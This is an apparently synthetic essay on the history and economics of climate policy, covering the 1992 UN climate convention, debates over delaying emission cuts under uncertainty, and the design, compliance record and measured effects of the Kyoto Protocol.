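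In the preamble, the negotiators acknowledged "many uncertainties" about the "timing, magnitude and regional patterns" of climate change, wording they took almost unchanged from the IPCC. Under Article 3.3 of the United Nations convention, governments that face a threat of grave or permanent harm should not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off precautions, though the precautions should be cost-effective. The governments that signed, including the United States, therefore gave up incomplete science as an excuse for delay but kept cost as a legitimate consideration. The article uses the verb "should" and does not name any measure that a country must take.

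Article 4.2 sets out the aim on emissions in two paragraphs. In paragraph (a), industrialised countries recognise that a return "by the end of the present decade to earlier levels" of emissions would help change the long-term trend, but the paragraph gives no baseline year. That appears in paragraph (b), on reporting, where countries describe their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. Together, the paragraphs express an aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000, but not a binding target.

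Biniaz calls these paragraphs "quite convoluted" and suspects that someone would have rejected them if they had been really clear. The surrounding duties are firmer. Industrialised countries must adopt policies to limit emissions, publish inventories and submit to reviews, but they can fulfil all these duties and still miss the aim.

This vagueness got the treaty through the US Senate without opposition. Republicans wanted assurances that the aim was not binding and that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate. According to Biniaz, Democrats were less satisfied than Republicans because they had wanted a binding target.

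A binding version would still have fallen far short of the goal in Article 2. In 1994 IPCC scientists concluded that if emissions were capped at their level at the time, carbon dioxide concentrations would keep rising for at least 200 years, reaching about 500 parts per million by 2100, compared with 353 in 1990. The United Nations legal history confirms that governments knew the convention's commitments were too weak when they adopted it. Nobody had offered a treaty that would have stabilised the climate, so the refusal of binding targets in 1992 deprived the world only of a first step and perhaps a habit of meeting obligations.

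### Was uncertainty the real reason?

Hecht and Tirpak say the American refusal of binding targets was "largely based on projected economic impacts", whereas the usual account is that governments were waiting for better science. Hecht and Tirpak's agency had lost the argument inside the administration, so they had a motive to make the winners look uninterested in science. But Kinney, who defended the American position, also says that climate change "was really all about energy and economics". Since people from both sides of the dispute agree that it was about economics, they are probably right.

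The economic projections were in dispute. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers thought that switching to cleaner energy could cost the United States between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. In early 1991 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the country could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost. Officials who cited "uncertainty" often meant uncertainty about these costs. Bromley, for example, asked for a better understanding of the consequences of programmes to reduce emissions. Hecht and Tirpak trace the opposition to targets to doubts about future fuel prices and the effects of a carbon tax, neither of which a better climate model would have resolved.

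Thatcher and Bush had the same IPCC report, so the science alone cannot explain why European governments asked for targets and the United States refused them. Governments could reasonably differ in how much risk they would accept, but the countries that expected to cut emissions cheaply mostly favoured targets, while big producers of fossil fuels mostly opposed them.

In April 1992, EPA and Energy Department analysts concluded that existing programmes would bring US emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 per cent of the 1990 level. Other governments assumed that the White House could now accept the target, since the US would nearly meet it anyway. The White House still refused, because its officials feared that faster growth or a change in fuel prices would push emissions higher, and that a binding commitment would then force them to take expensive measures they could not foresee.

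So expected cost also explains only part of the refusal. The officials were refusing an open-ended obligation, and ideology probably mattered. Hecht and Tirpak attribute the preference for voluntary aims to Republican views about government interference, and also mention a general mistrust of European intentions. It is hard to say how much of this was principle and how much was pressure, since Wampler describes the administration retreating as business opposition grew.

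Some of the scientific doubt was sincere. Sununu, an engineer, tested new theories on a climate model he kept on his own computer, and he told the cabinet that the models behind the warnings were fundamentally flawed. People in the White House also read a report by the Marshall Institute. The Washington think tank promised answers within three to five years if the government paid for better computer modelling, and anyone who believed this had a respectable reason to wait.

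The expected cost of limits on emissions also affects how much scientific certainty an official wants before adopting them. Suppose that limits would cost $100 billion and would prevent $300 billion of damage if warming turns out to be serious. They are worth adopting if the chance of serious warming is above one in three. An official who thinks they would cost $200 billion will want a chance above two in three. He will sincerely say that the science isn't firm enough, although he may agree on every scientific point with someone who accepts the lower estimate.

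In April 1993 the new president, Bill Clinton, committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. No scientific discovery in the meantime explained the change, and a new president had been enough to remove the scientific objection. The resistance to paying remained. Congress rejected Clinton's proposed energy tax, and his plan relied partly on voluntary programmes.

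The United States therefore seems to have refused a binding target mainly because of the cost and because it disliked binding obligations. Scientific doubt contributed less, by making the costs harder to defend. If that is right, the claim that governments delayed limits to wait for better science is only partly true of the United States, the country that mattered most. Firmer findings alone would probably not have persuaded it to sign a binding target in 1992. Cheaper ways to cut emissions, or a cap on what any country would have to spend, might have.

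The episode is also weak evidence about governments that wait in good faith. Such a government could say in advance which finding would make it act, and Sununu and Bromley do not seem to have named one. But the agencies that backed the IPCC to gain time helped create the body whose report led them to negotiate. Even when a government asks for more evidence as a delaying tactic, that evidence can make further delay harder to defend.

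## The economic case for delay in the 1990s and the replies

In April 1990 the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger heard two opposing positions on climate policy at a White House conference on global change. Neither seemed to him to be based on a scientific evaluation of the problem. He and Xingjian Jiang, a graduate researcher at the University of Illinois, set out to calculate how urgent the problem was.

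Schlesinger and Jiang (1991), in *A Phased-in approach to greenhouse-gas-induced climatic change*, describe what they did. They used the simple model of the atmosphere and ocean with which they had made projections for the IPCC. In one run, emissions began at once to move from the IPCC's business-as-usual scenario to one of its lower scenarios, a change that took 20 years. In another run, the same change began ten years later. The delay lost at most 5 per cent of the reduction in warming that the change could achieve by 2100. They got this result at every climate sensitivity they tried, from 0.5 to 4.5°C. (Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air causes.)

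The 5 per cent is a share of the warming that governments could prevent, not of total warming. Suppose a prompt start would hold warming in 2100 to 2°C instead of 4°C. A start ten years later would then hold it to 2.1°C at worst. The difference is small because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere over more than a century, so ten years of extra emissions add little to the total. Schlesinger and Jiang had shown that waiting did little harm to the climate, but they did not estimate what the cuts would cost, so economists still had to show that waiting saved money.

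*Nature* published the result in March 1991, a month after governments began negotiating the climate convention. An unnamed official cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Global Warming Action Seen Not Urgent* thought the study appeared to justify President Bush's go-slow approach, but added that Bush did not believe the measures could wait indefinitely. The scientists wanted a "crash program" of research so that nobody would waste the time they had found was available. Schlesinger told the newspaper that his work supported phasing in cuts, not doing nothing. He compared the problem to life insurance, which a sensible parent buys, but not in ten times the amount the family needs.

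Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, pointed out that Schlesinger wrote the paper before other scientists suggested that sulphur pollution was masking some of the warming. Schlesinger was already working on a version that included sulphur. A more sensitive climate would not have changed the percentage much, since it held across the whole range of sensitivities, but each percentage point would have meant more warming.

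A bigger weakness is that the result holds only if the delay ends after ten years. Someone who repeated the calculation in 2000, looking ahead to 2110, would probably have found another small penalty and could have recommended waiting another ten years. Each postponement seems to add only a small penalty by this method, but a century of them would lose the whole benefit.

Governments can revise their decision to act or wait as they learn more. James Hammitt, Robert Lempert and Schlesinger took this into account in a 1992 paper in *Nature*. Their hypothetical government makes either moderate or aggressive emissions cuts for a decade, then follows the cheapest policy that keeps warming below a chosen limit. Starting with moderate cuts was cheaper unless the limit was strict relative to the climate's sensitivity. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt later tested the same two options, for 1992 to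 2002, against abrupt climate change in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*. In both papers, even the moderate option cut emissions.

In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued that the debate over targets and timetables was a distraction. They wanted governments to spend the decade developing technologies that reduce emissions, reforming institutions and giving technical help to poorer countries, so that the world could make large cuts later if necessary. Following this advice would have required substantial government work and spending in the 1990s.

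### Four reasons to cut later

The 1992 convention committed governments to stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations without saying at what level or by what route. The final concentration of carbon dioxide depends mainly on total emissions, so a government with a fixed limit has something like a budget, which it can use early or late. IPCC scientists had drawn paths on which emissions soon fell below business as usual. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew paths on which emissions followed business as usual for some decades and then fell steeply.

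Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, lists their four reasons for thinking that later cuts would be cheaper:

1. Power stations last for decades, and it costs less to replace them when they wear out than to scrap them early.
2. Alternatives to fossil fuels will become cheaper as technology improves.
3. Money that nobody spends on cuts today can earn a return. At 5 per cent a year, $14 invested now will pay for $100 of cuts in 40 years.
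4. The oceans and plants slowly take up carbon dioxide. A tonne that people emit early has more time to leave the air before the deadline, so the total budget is a little larger if they spend it early.

Tol adds that the first two reasons require preparation. If a country plans to replace its coal plants as they wear out, someone must develop the replacements before then.

Several teams of modellers supported the conclusion by comparing the two kinds of path to a limit of 550 parts per million. The IPCC reported in 2001 that the path with the slower start cost less. Richels, Edmonds and two co-authors used four economic models to estimate the cost of a proposal like the one small island states had made, in a paper for the proceedings of a workshop near Vienna (Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1996, *Climate Change*). Under this proposal, rich countries would return to their 1990 emissions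 by 2000 and cut another 20 per cent by 2010. The cost fell by more than 80 per cent if countries could make the same total cuts wherever and whenever they were cheapest.

Much of that saving came from letting rich countries pay for cuts in poorer ones, not from waiting. When the modellers allowed this but kept the yearly schedule, the cost still fell by well over half. The results therefore supported international trading in emission rights at least as strongly as they supported delay.

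### Inertia and learning by doing

Michael Grubb, an energy specialist at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied in the same volume. He thought every economic argument for putting off cuts was matched by one for making them soon, and that a sensible policy lay in between.

On technology, he argued that the models wrongly treated falling prices as something that happens with time, whatever governments do. Companies do most energy research, and they do it where they expect customers. The cost of wind power fell to about a third of its earlier level during the 1980s, while California was creating an artificial market for it. Economists call this kind of improvement through experience "learning by doing", and it doesn't happen if everyone waits.

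Richels and his co-authors answered that faster progress in energy might mean slower progress elsewhere in the economy. An engineer who works on wind turbines can't also be improving machine tools. Grubb considered the evidence for this trade-off slim but thought it deserved study.

Grubb's other main argument was inertia. In Wigley and his colleagues' central path, emissions rose for about 40 years, from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year to about 11 billion. Grubb calculated that this meant building at least as much new carbon-burning equipment as all the world's energy systems then contained, and the world did go on to build a great deal of it. Under the plan, owners would have to replace this equipment with carbon-free sources over the following decades. The models included the power stations but left out most of what develops around them, such as mines, railways, suburbs and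 trained workers.

Hurried changes usually cost more than gradual ones. Suppose the cost of cutting emissions in a decade is the square of the size of the cut. A country that cuts 40 units evenly over four decades pays 10² four times, or 400. If it waits two decades and makes the same cut in the next two, it pays 20² twice, or 800. Discounting favours delay because the spending comes later, so whether delay costs more overall depends on the interest rate and on how sharply costs rise with haste. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong looked at sectors separately in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* and found that differences in how fast sectors can change matter most after a 20-year delay, or if governments underestimate the growth of transport.

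Grubb also pointed out that discounting applies to damage too. Delaying emissions cuts moves their cost into the future but brings the harm from warming closer. He estimated that the delayed path would raise the average rate of temperature change over the following 50 years by more than 20 per cent, and the modellers had left out any harm from this.

The two sides were closer than the argument suggests. Tol calculated the least-cost path for emissions cuts with and without learning by doing. In most cases the cuts started small and grew, and they never started at zero. He found that learning by doing generally called for larger cuts at the start, while paid research allowed smaller ones. Grubb wanted steady pressure from the beginning and Wigley's group wanted preparation first, but neither argued that governments should do nothing for a decade.

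### Which limit?

Wigley's group, and the modellers who compared the costs of the two kinds of path, started from an assumed concentration limit. The IPCC called 550 parts per million "purely arbitrary", and the Swedish energy researcher Christian Azar was among those who stressed how much depends on this choice. In the models, governments could wait ten or twenty years at little cost if the limit was 550 or more, but had to make substantial cuts immediately if it was 450 or less. An economist could therefore support either policy with the same model by changing the limit. The temperature goals that governments later adopted in Paris require a concentration well below 550.

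Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, asked what a government should do if it doesn't yet know the safe limit for atmospheric CO2. They gave equal odds to 450, 550 and 650 parts per million and assumed that the right figure would become clear some decades later. Although the average is 550, the best policy under this uncertainty includes significant early cuts, because economies are slow to change direction. A government that has been heading for 550 and discovers that it needs 450 must change course very fast, which costs more than it would save if 650 turned out to be safe. Without this inertia, it could wait to learn the limit before acting.

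Grubb had warned that if the world followed the delayed path until 2020 and then found that it had to stay below 450 ppm, it would have to dismantle or convert more than two-thirds of its carbon-burning infrastructure within 30 years.

*Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (Yohe, 2007) compares this reasoning with the US central bank's. Alan Greenspan, then the bank's chairman, explained in 2003 that it had acted against deflation even though most models did not forecast it. He treated uncertainty as a reason to insure against the risk, while the White House at the time cited uncertainty about the climate as a reason to hold back. Yohe also mentions his earlier work, in which 30 years without emissions cuts put some temperature limits out of reach.

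### A sound calculation and bad politics

John Firor, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, had a different objection to Schlesinger and Jiang. He told the Los Angeles Times it would take decades to get people organised to reduce emissions. Waiting ten years might be "a perfectly sound calculation", he said, but it was "not a good political calculation".

The economists' paths all depend on later governments making the steepest cuts, decades after the schedule is drawn up. Tol explains why they might refuse. On the least-cost path, later generations usually pay a larger share of their income for cuts than earlier ones do. By then the cost has gone up while the damage they can prevent has hardly changed, so they have a reason to relax the limit. Compensating them in advance doesn't solve the problem, because they could take the money and relax the limit anyway.

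Tol's alternative is a path on which every generation gives up the same share of its income. It requires larger cuts at the start than the least-cost path, though the cuts still grow as technology improves. By this standard, in one of the models he cites, Wigley's path to 550 puts too much of the burden on later generations, and the IPCC's puts too much on the present one. In *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty* (1997), Tol also argued that a government that cares about the limit should cut more now if there is some chance that later governments will care less about it.

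Firor's argument has a limit too, because early cuts also depend on later politicians, who can repeal them. Expensive measures are more likely to be repealed. Congress rejected President Clinton's energy tax in 1993, before anyone had paid it. An early start seems most useful if it produces something hard to undo, such as a cheaper technology or companies that want the policy to continue.

### When better evidence later should change the choice now

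*The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster 2000) traces the argument for caution to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974. Suppose a company wants to build a dam that would flood a valley, and the valley may contain a plant of great medical value. If the government refuses, it can still allow the dam later if the plant turns out to be worthless, but nobody can bring back a flooded valley if the plant turns out to be valuable. The chance of learning more is therefore a reason to flood less now.

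Irreversible spending, such as the spending on scrubbers in Pindyck's example, is a reason to wait. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning more can favor either acting now or waiting. Webster asked when that prospect makes any difference at all. If two governments hold the same beliefs about climate change, but one expects scientists to settle the question in ten years and the other expects them never to, should they choose different policies today?

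Let x₁ be emissions now, x₂ emissions later, and θ the unknown severity of the damage. C₁ and C₂ are the total costs in the two periods, including both cuts and damage, and E means the average over the possible values of θ. The government that will never learn has to choose one x₂ for all cases:

$$\min_{x_1}\left\{E[C_1(x_1,\theta)]+\min_{x_2}E[C_2(x_1,x_2,\theta)]\right\}$$

The government that will learn can choose a different x₂ for each value of θ:

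$$\min_{x_1}\left\{E[C_1(x_1,\theta)]+E\left[\min_{x_2}C_2(x_1,x_2,\theta)\right]\right\}$$

Now suppose that today's emissions don't affect the marginal cost of later emissions, which is what one more tonne later adds to the total. In symbols:

$$\frac{\partial^2 C_2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}=0$$

The later cost then splits into one part that depends on today's emissions and another that depends on later emissions, C₂ = A(x₁, θ) + B(x₂, θ). The first government faces

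$$\min_{x_1}E[C_1+A]+\min_{x_2}E[B]$$

and the second faces

$$\min_{x_1}E[C_1+A]+E\left[\min_{x_2}B\right]$$

The first term is the same whether or not a government expects better evidence, so it should emit the same amount today in either case. Learning is valuable because it makes the second term smaller, but nothing the government does today changes that gain. Today's emissions may still do enormous harm later, through A, and the government should take that harm into account in the same way whether or not it expects better evidence.

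The prospect of learning affects today's best choice only if that choice changes later marginal costs, and it can then justify either higher or lower emissions now. Suppose that a country emits 12 units in each of two periods if it does nothing, and that the cost of a cut in either period is half the square of its size. Damage is either zero or the square of total emissions, with equal odds. If the country will never learn which, its best policy is to emit 4 units in each period. If it will learn before the second period, it should emit 6 units in the first, then 12 if the gas is harmless and none if it is harmful. It can emit more in the first period because it will be able to stop in the second if the gas proves harmful.

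In another country, drastic cuts would cost 60, but a programme that costs 5 today would reduce the cost of the cuts to 30. There is a one-in-four chance that warming will do damage of 100 unless the country makes the cuts, and otherwise it will do none. A government that will never learn which case it faces has no use for the programme, because even cuts at 30 would cost more than the expected damage of 25. A government that will learn this before deciding makes the cuts only in the bad case, so their expected cost is 15 without the programme and 7.5 with it. The programme then saves 7.5 for an outlay of 5, so it is worth starting today, but only because the government expects better evidence.

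Webster used a model of the world economy and climate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test whether expecting to learn more later should change a government's first decision. The first decision covered 2010 to 2019 and the second covered the rest of the century. What the government learned greatly changed its second decision, but the best first decision was to set no emissions limits, with or without learning. When Webster stretched the first period to forty years and varied the discount rate from zero to 10 per cent, the best first decision was still almost always the same with learning as without it. The two differed only if he made severe damage far more likely than experts believed.

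The reason was that today's policy hardly changed later marginal costs in the model. Webster then added a strong version of Grubb's idea that early limits make later technology cheaper. If expected damage was moderate, the prospect of learning now called for stricter initial limits, because the government would most regret being unprepared for bad news. If expected damage was high, it called for looser initial limits, because the government would most regret having spent too much if the news was good.

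Webster concluded that disputes about waiting for evidence were really about how much the cuts and the warming would cost. This fits the American refusal of binding targets in 1992, which had more to do with expected costs than with the science. But Webster thought it was too early to dismiss learning from new evidence, because the models left out the effects that would make it matter. Grubb, in his arguments about inertia and learning by doing, claimed that policy today changes the marginal cost of later cuts. If Grubb was right, the models economists used to support delay left out the part of the economy on which the case for waiting depends.

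### Evidence that depends on what governments do

In Webster's model the truth simply arrives after ten years. Sometimes a government has to do something to find out. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that people who doubt that humans cause global warming have a reason to reduce emissions, as an experiment. They write the change in temperature in each period as

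$$\Delta T=\alpha+\beta c+\varepsilon$$

where c is emissions, α is natural warming and ε is the random variation of the weather. A sceptic thinks that either α or β might be zero. At some level of emissions both theories predict the same warming, and more years of data at that level can't tell them apart. If emissions move well away from it, the predictions separate.

Raising emissions would test whether they cause warming just as well as cutting them would. But if emissions do turn out to cause warming, nobody can take the extra gas back, whereas a country that cut needlessly can raise its emissions again. Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite acid rain as a precedent. Norwegians disputed for years whether people were making their lakes acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions sharply anyway, the acidity fell after several years, and sceptics changed their minds.

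The climate experiment would be slow, because it takes about 15 years to distinguish the effect from normal variation in the weather. The model also has a single decision-maker for the whole world, and an emissions cut by the United States alone in 1992 would have been a much weaker test. American officials worried more about the cost of emissions limits, which they could have learned about much sooner from a modest trial. Van Wijnbergen and Willems favour a temporary carbon tax, an idea they take from the economist Charles Kolstad, because a government can withdraw it and companies can respond without buying equipment they might regret.

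Evidence about climate damage may also come from the damage itself. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) models a planner for the whole world who doesn't know how steeply damage will rise with temperature. The planner finds out at a random moment after warming passes 1.5°C, and the chance of finding out rises as the planet gets hotter. The planner can therefore wait for better evidence only by letting the planet warm. The planner also pays for research that might lead to a completely clean technology.

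The best policy in this model includes a substantial response from the start, which the planner adjusts once the answer is known. The planner spends less on research in a simulation where the news about damage is good, and more in one where it is bad. A planner who worries more about uncertainty also spends more on research, because success would remove one of the main sources of worry. Beyond a certain point, more worry reduces research spending, because the planner is also deterred by the chance that research will fail. Barnett and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, and the model is too simple to provide a carbon price. But it shows that a government can have good reason to start early even if it expects to learn a great deal.

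### A worked example

In a simple example, acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm completely. Without action, there is a 0.3 probability of severe harm and a 0.7 probability of none. A government that waits learns whether the harm will be severe and acts only if it will. Economists have since built more elaborate models of this kind for the adoption of AI.

| If the harm is severe, a government that waits pays | Total in that case | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
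|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for late action and 10 for damage already done | 20 | 6 | Wait |
| 20 for late action and 30 for damage already done | 50 | 15 | Act now |
| Either 20, as in the first row, or 100 if the harm comes before the evidence, with equal odds | 60 | 18 | Act now |

In the first row, waiting is cheaper because the government probably won't have to act at all. The second row has the same probability of severe harm and changes only the cost of acting late, which is what Grubb and Wigley's group disagreed about. A government in the second row gains little from more research into how likely the harm is, unless that research could lower the estimate below 0.2, the probability at which the two choices cost the same.

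The third row keeps the low price of late action but allows for the possibility that the warning comes too late. Let q be the probability that the evidence comes first. Waiting is cheaper if

$$0.3\,[\,20q+100(1-q)\,]<10$$

which means that q has to be above 5/6. So a government that wants to wait needs to be fairly confident that it will see the danger in time, even though the danger itself is unlikely.

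All three rows assume that early action works. If it has only an even chance of preventing the harm, and a government whose measure fails is no better off than one that waited, then acting now in the third row costs 10 plus half of 18, or 19. Waiting costs 18, so it is again slightly cheaper. Acting now is cheaper only if it has more than about a 56 per cent chance of working.

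## The Kyoto Protocol and what weakened it, 1995 to 2012

At their first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, the members of the UN climate convention decided that the 1992 agreement, with its non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, was "not adequate". The resulting decision, the Berlin Mandate, is in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995). By 1997, governments were to negotiate numerical limits on industrialised countries' emissions after 2000, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. They would not ask developing countries for new commitments.

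Governments justified the exemption by pointing out that industrialised countries had released the largest share of greenhouse gases, while emissions per person in developing countries were still low and would have to grow as those countries escaped poverty. In *What Does Stabilizing Greenhouse Gas Concentrations Mean?*, Jacoby, Schmalensee and Reiner put emissions at 5.6 tonnes of carbon per person in the United States and 0.2 tonnes in India. But they also showed that the exemption could not last, because on the IPCC's path to 550 parts per million, the limit that the European Union favoured, the world's average emissions per person could never exceed a quarter of the rich countries' 1990 level.

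*Global Climate Change*, Morrissey's 1996 report to Congress, records that small island states wanted industrialised countries to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, and that Germany proposed 10 per cent by the same year. In July 1996 the Clinton administration called publicly for binding targets for the first time, but rejected any date as early as 2005. Its negotiators preferred a date between 2010 and 2020, which would let companies replace equipment as it wore out. Economists had given the same reason for delaying cuts.

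### The Senate's conditions

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a treaty that limits industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries accept "new specific scheduled commitments" for the same period. It also should not sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but ratifying a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

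The senators cited job losses, energy costs and a forecast that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. They did not mention doubt about the science.

No treaty could satisfy both the Senate and the Berlin Mandate. American negotiators had proposed an intermediate category for the more advanced developing countries and a promise to negotiate binding limits for everyone by 2005. Papers released by the National Security Archive (2015) show that most governments rejected both ideas as outside the mandate. China, India and Brazil replied that rich countries had caused global warming and should pay for the clean-up. Some American officials thought industry lobbies had created the issue of developing countries' commitments as a "red herring" to derail the talks. Lobbying can only be part of the explanation, because labour unions also worried about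 competition, and the resolution's sponsors included many Democrats.

The administration could not agree on a target either. *Kyoto Redux?* (Wampler, 2009) includes memos in which a Treasury official mocked his colleagues' faith in "warm and fuzzy technologies (such as windmills and solar power)". Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, seemed to prefer no target at all. Janet Yellen, the president's chief economic adviser, thought even a 2040 deadline for returning emissions to 1990 levels would be aggressive. Kathleen McGinty, who led the White House's environmental council, said other governments were unlikely to accept anything weaker than 1990 levels by 2010. The European Union was asking for 15 per cent below 1990 levels by the same year.

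The economists' case for later cuts had reached the White House. Treasury officials wanted to tell President Clinton that the faster schedule would cost vastly more but help the climate only slightly more. His briefing notes also included a warning that other countries might never make their cuts if the United States put off its own, a risk that models of least-cost paths usually left out.

Under the plan Clinton's advisers settled on, industrialised countries would first agree on emissions limits in Kyoto, and Clinton would withhold the treaty from the Senate until the main developing countries had accepted limits too. Those countries never accepted limits, so he never submitted the treaty.

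### What governments agreed in Kyoto

The protocol of December 1997 limited the emissions of 38 industrialised countries and former communist economies to a combined total about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. The limits applied to the total for 2008 to 2012, so one cold winter would not put a country in breach.

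Morel and Shishlov (2014) describe the trading system in *Ex-Post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*. Each country received one allowance for every tonne it was allowed to emit. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6 per cent cut would get 470 million allowances for the five years. If it emitted 500 million tonnes over that period, it would need another 30 million. It could buy them from a country with allowances to spare, or earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions abroad, including in developing countries.

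Spare allowances were plentiful because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990. By 1997 the former communist members were emitting 2.2 billion tonnes a year less than in their base years, but the protocol still gave them allowances based on the old figures. They could therefore sell allowances for cuts that had happened for other reasons, which critics called "hot air". Negotiators knew this and expected the United States to be a large buyer. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Too hot to handle?* (2009) identifies Russia as by far the largest holder of spare allowances.

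Land-use rules also helped a few countries. A country whose forests and fields were a net source of emissions in 1990 could add those emissions to its baseline, which raised Australia's baseline by almost a third.

A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. It faced no fine and no trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty. It could also escape the penalty by refusing a limit for the next period or by leaving the treaty with a year's notice. Huggins (2015) adds in *The Desirability of Depoliticization* that governments only partly achieved the neutral, rule-based compliance procedure they had planned.

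### Departures and a late start

President George W. Bush, whose father had refused binding targets in 1992, rejected the protocol in March 2001. He cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Administration Speaks with Forked Tongue on Global Warming* (2002). In June he called the treaty "fatally flawed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Turns His Back on Global Warming Treaty*. He argued that nobody could say with certainty how much warming was dangerous, that the cuts were unattainable, and that the treaty set no limit for China. He offered money for research and technology but no national target or timetable. Eileen Claussen, a former Clinton negotiator, called the policy "a throwback to a time when we knew much less".

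A year later the administration sent the UN a report that blamed human activity for climate change. Bush distanced himself from it and said Kyoto "would seriously damage the American economy". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, complained of double-talk. As in 1993, it was easier to change the official position on the science than to overcome the resistance to paying.

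The protocol could enter into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for 17, so once the United States had rejected the protocol, Russia could block it alone. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, less than three years before its limits began to apply.

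Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that it was leaving the protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that complying would mean sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad, and objected that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the end of the first period, and Canada faced no penalty.

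In 2012 governments agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, with a combined cut of 18 per cent from 1990 levels. Japan and Russia did not take on new limits. The amendment that created this period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*).

### How far emissions fell, and why

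*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found from the final accounts that all 36 countries that stayed in the treaty for the first period complied. Nine, including Japan and Spain, emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with allowances or credits. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions under the treaty. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed, so the group as a whole did not need trading to comply. The Soviet-era surplus was equal to 2.2 billion tonnes of that shortfall.

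Using slightly earlier data, Morel and Shishlov calculated that the members had cut their emissions by 24 per cent, compared with a combined target of 4 per cent. About four-fifths of the reduction had happened before governments adopted the protocol. Morel and Shishlov also estimated what would have happened if negotiators had removed the surplus by setting stricter limits, and if the United States and Canada had stayed in. The table, in billions of tonnes a year, is based on their figures, which leave out forests and land use.

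| | Surplus left in | Surplus removed |
|---|---|---|
| The 36 members | 2.2 below the limit | 0.03 above |
| With the United States and Canada | 1.0 below | 1.2 above |

So even with the United States and Canada, the countries would have met their overall limit without extra effort. They were already under it in 1997. The treaty would have required much extra effort only if it had included both countries and removed the surplus. This calculation uses actual emissions, and both countries might have emitted less if the treaty had bound them. It also reflects some luck, because emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis.

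Countries can meet an emissions limit for reasons unrelated to the limit. To estimate the protocol's own effect, *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) compared members with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries without targets whose earlier emissions resembled those of the members. The members later emitted about 7 per cent less than this comparison predicted. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2016) matched countries with and without targets and also found a measurable reduction. Nguyen and colleagues put that reduction at 7 per cent.

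But Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied synthetic controls to the major emitters and found "very little evidence" that the targets had reduced emissions. Maamoun estimated the effect on the members as a group, and a modest average effect can be hard to detect in any one country. Nguyen and colleagues' estimate of about 9 per cent is hard to interpret because they count ratification by any country, including China, which had no limit to meet.

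If the 7 per cent estimate is right, the protocol cut emissions by roughly 0.7 billion tonnes a year. The 36 members produced about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2010. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2012.

### The case against starting with targets

Some critics who took the danger seriously thought governments had started with the wrong measures. Just before Kyoto, Jacoby, Prinn and Schmalensee, in *Needed*, used an MIT climate model to test the European proposal for a 15 per cent cut. If industrialised countries made the cut by 2010 and held their emissions there for the rest of the century, they would prevent only about 20 per cent of the projected warming by 2100, because emissions elsewhere would keep growing. To stabilise carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million without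 help from developing countries, they would need to bring their emissions below zero around 2050.

Jacoby and his co-authors opposed waiting for proof, comparing it to smelling smoke at home and doing nothing until flames appear. They wanted governments to invest in carbon-free energy and to build institutions that could tighten limits and bring in poorer countries over time. Their model was the world trade system, which had taken 50 years to develop.

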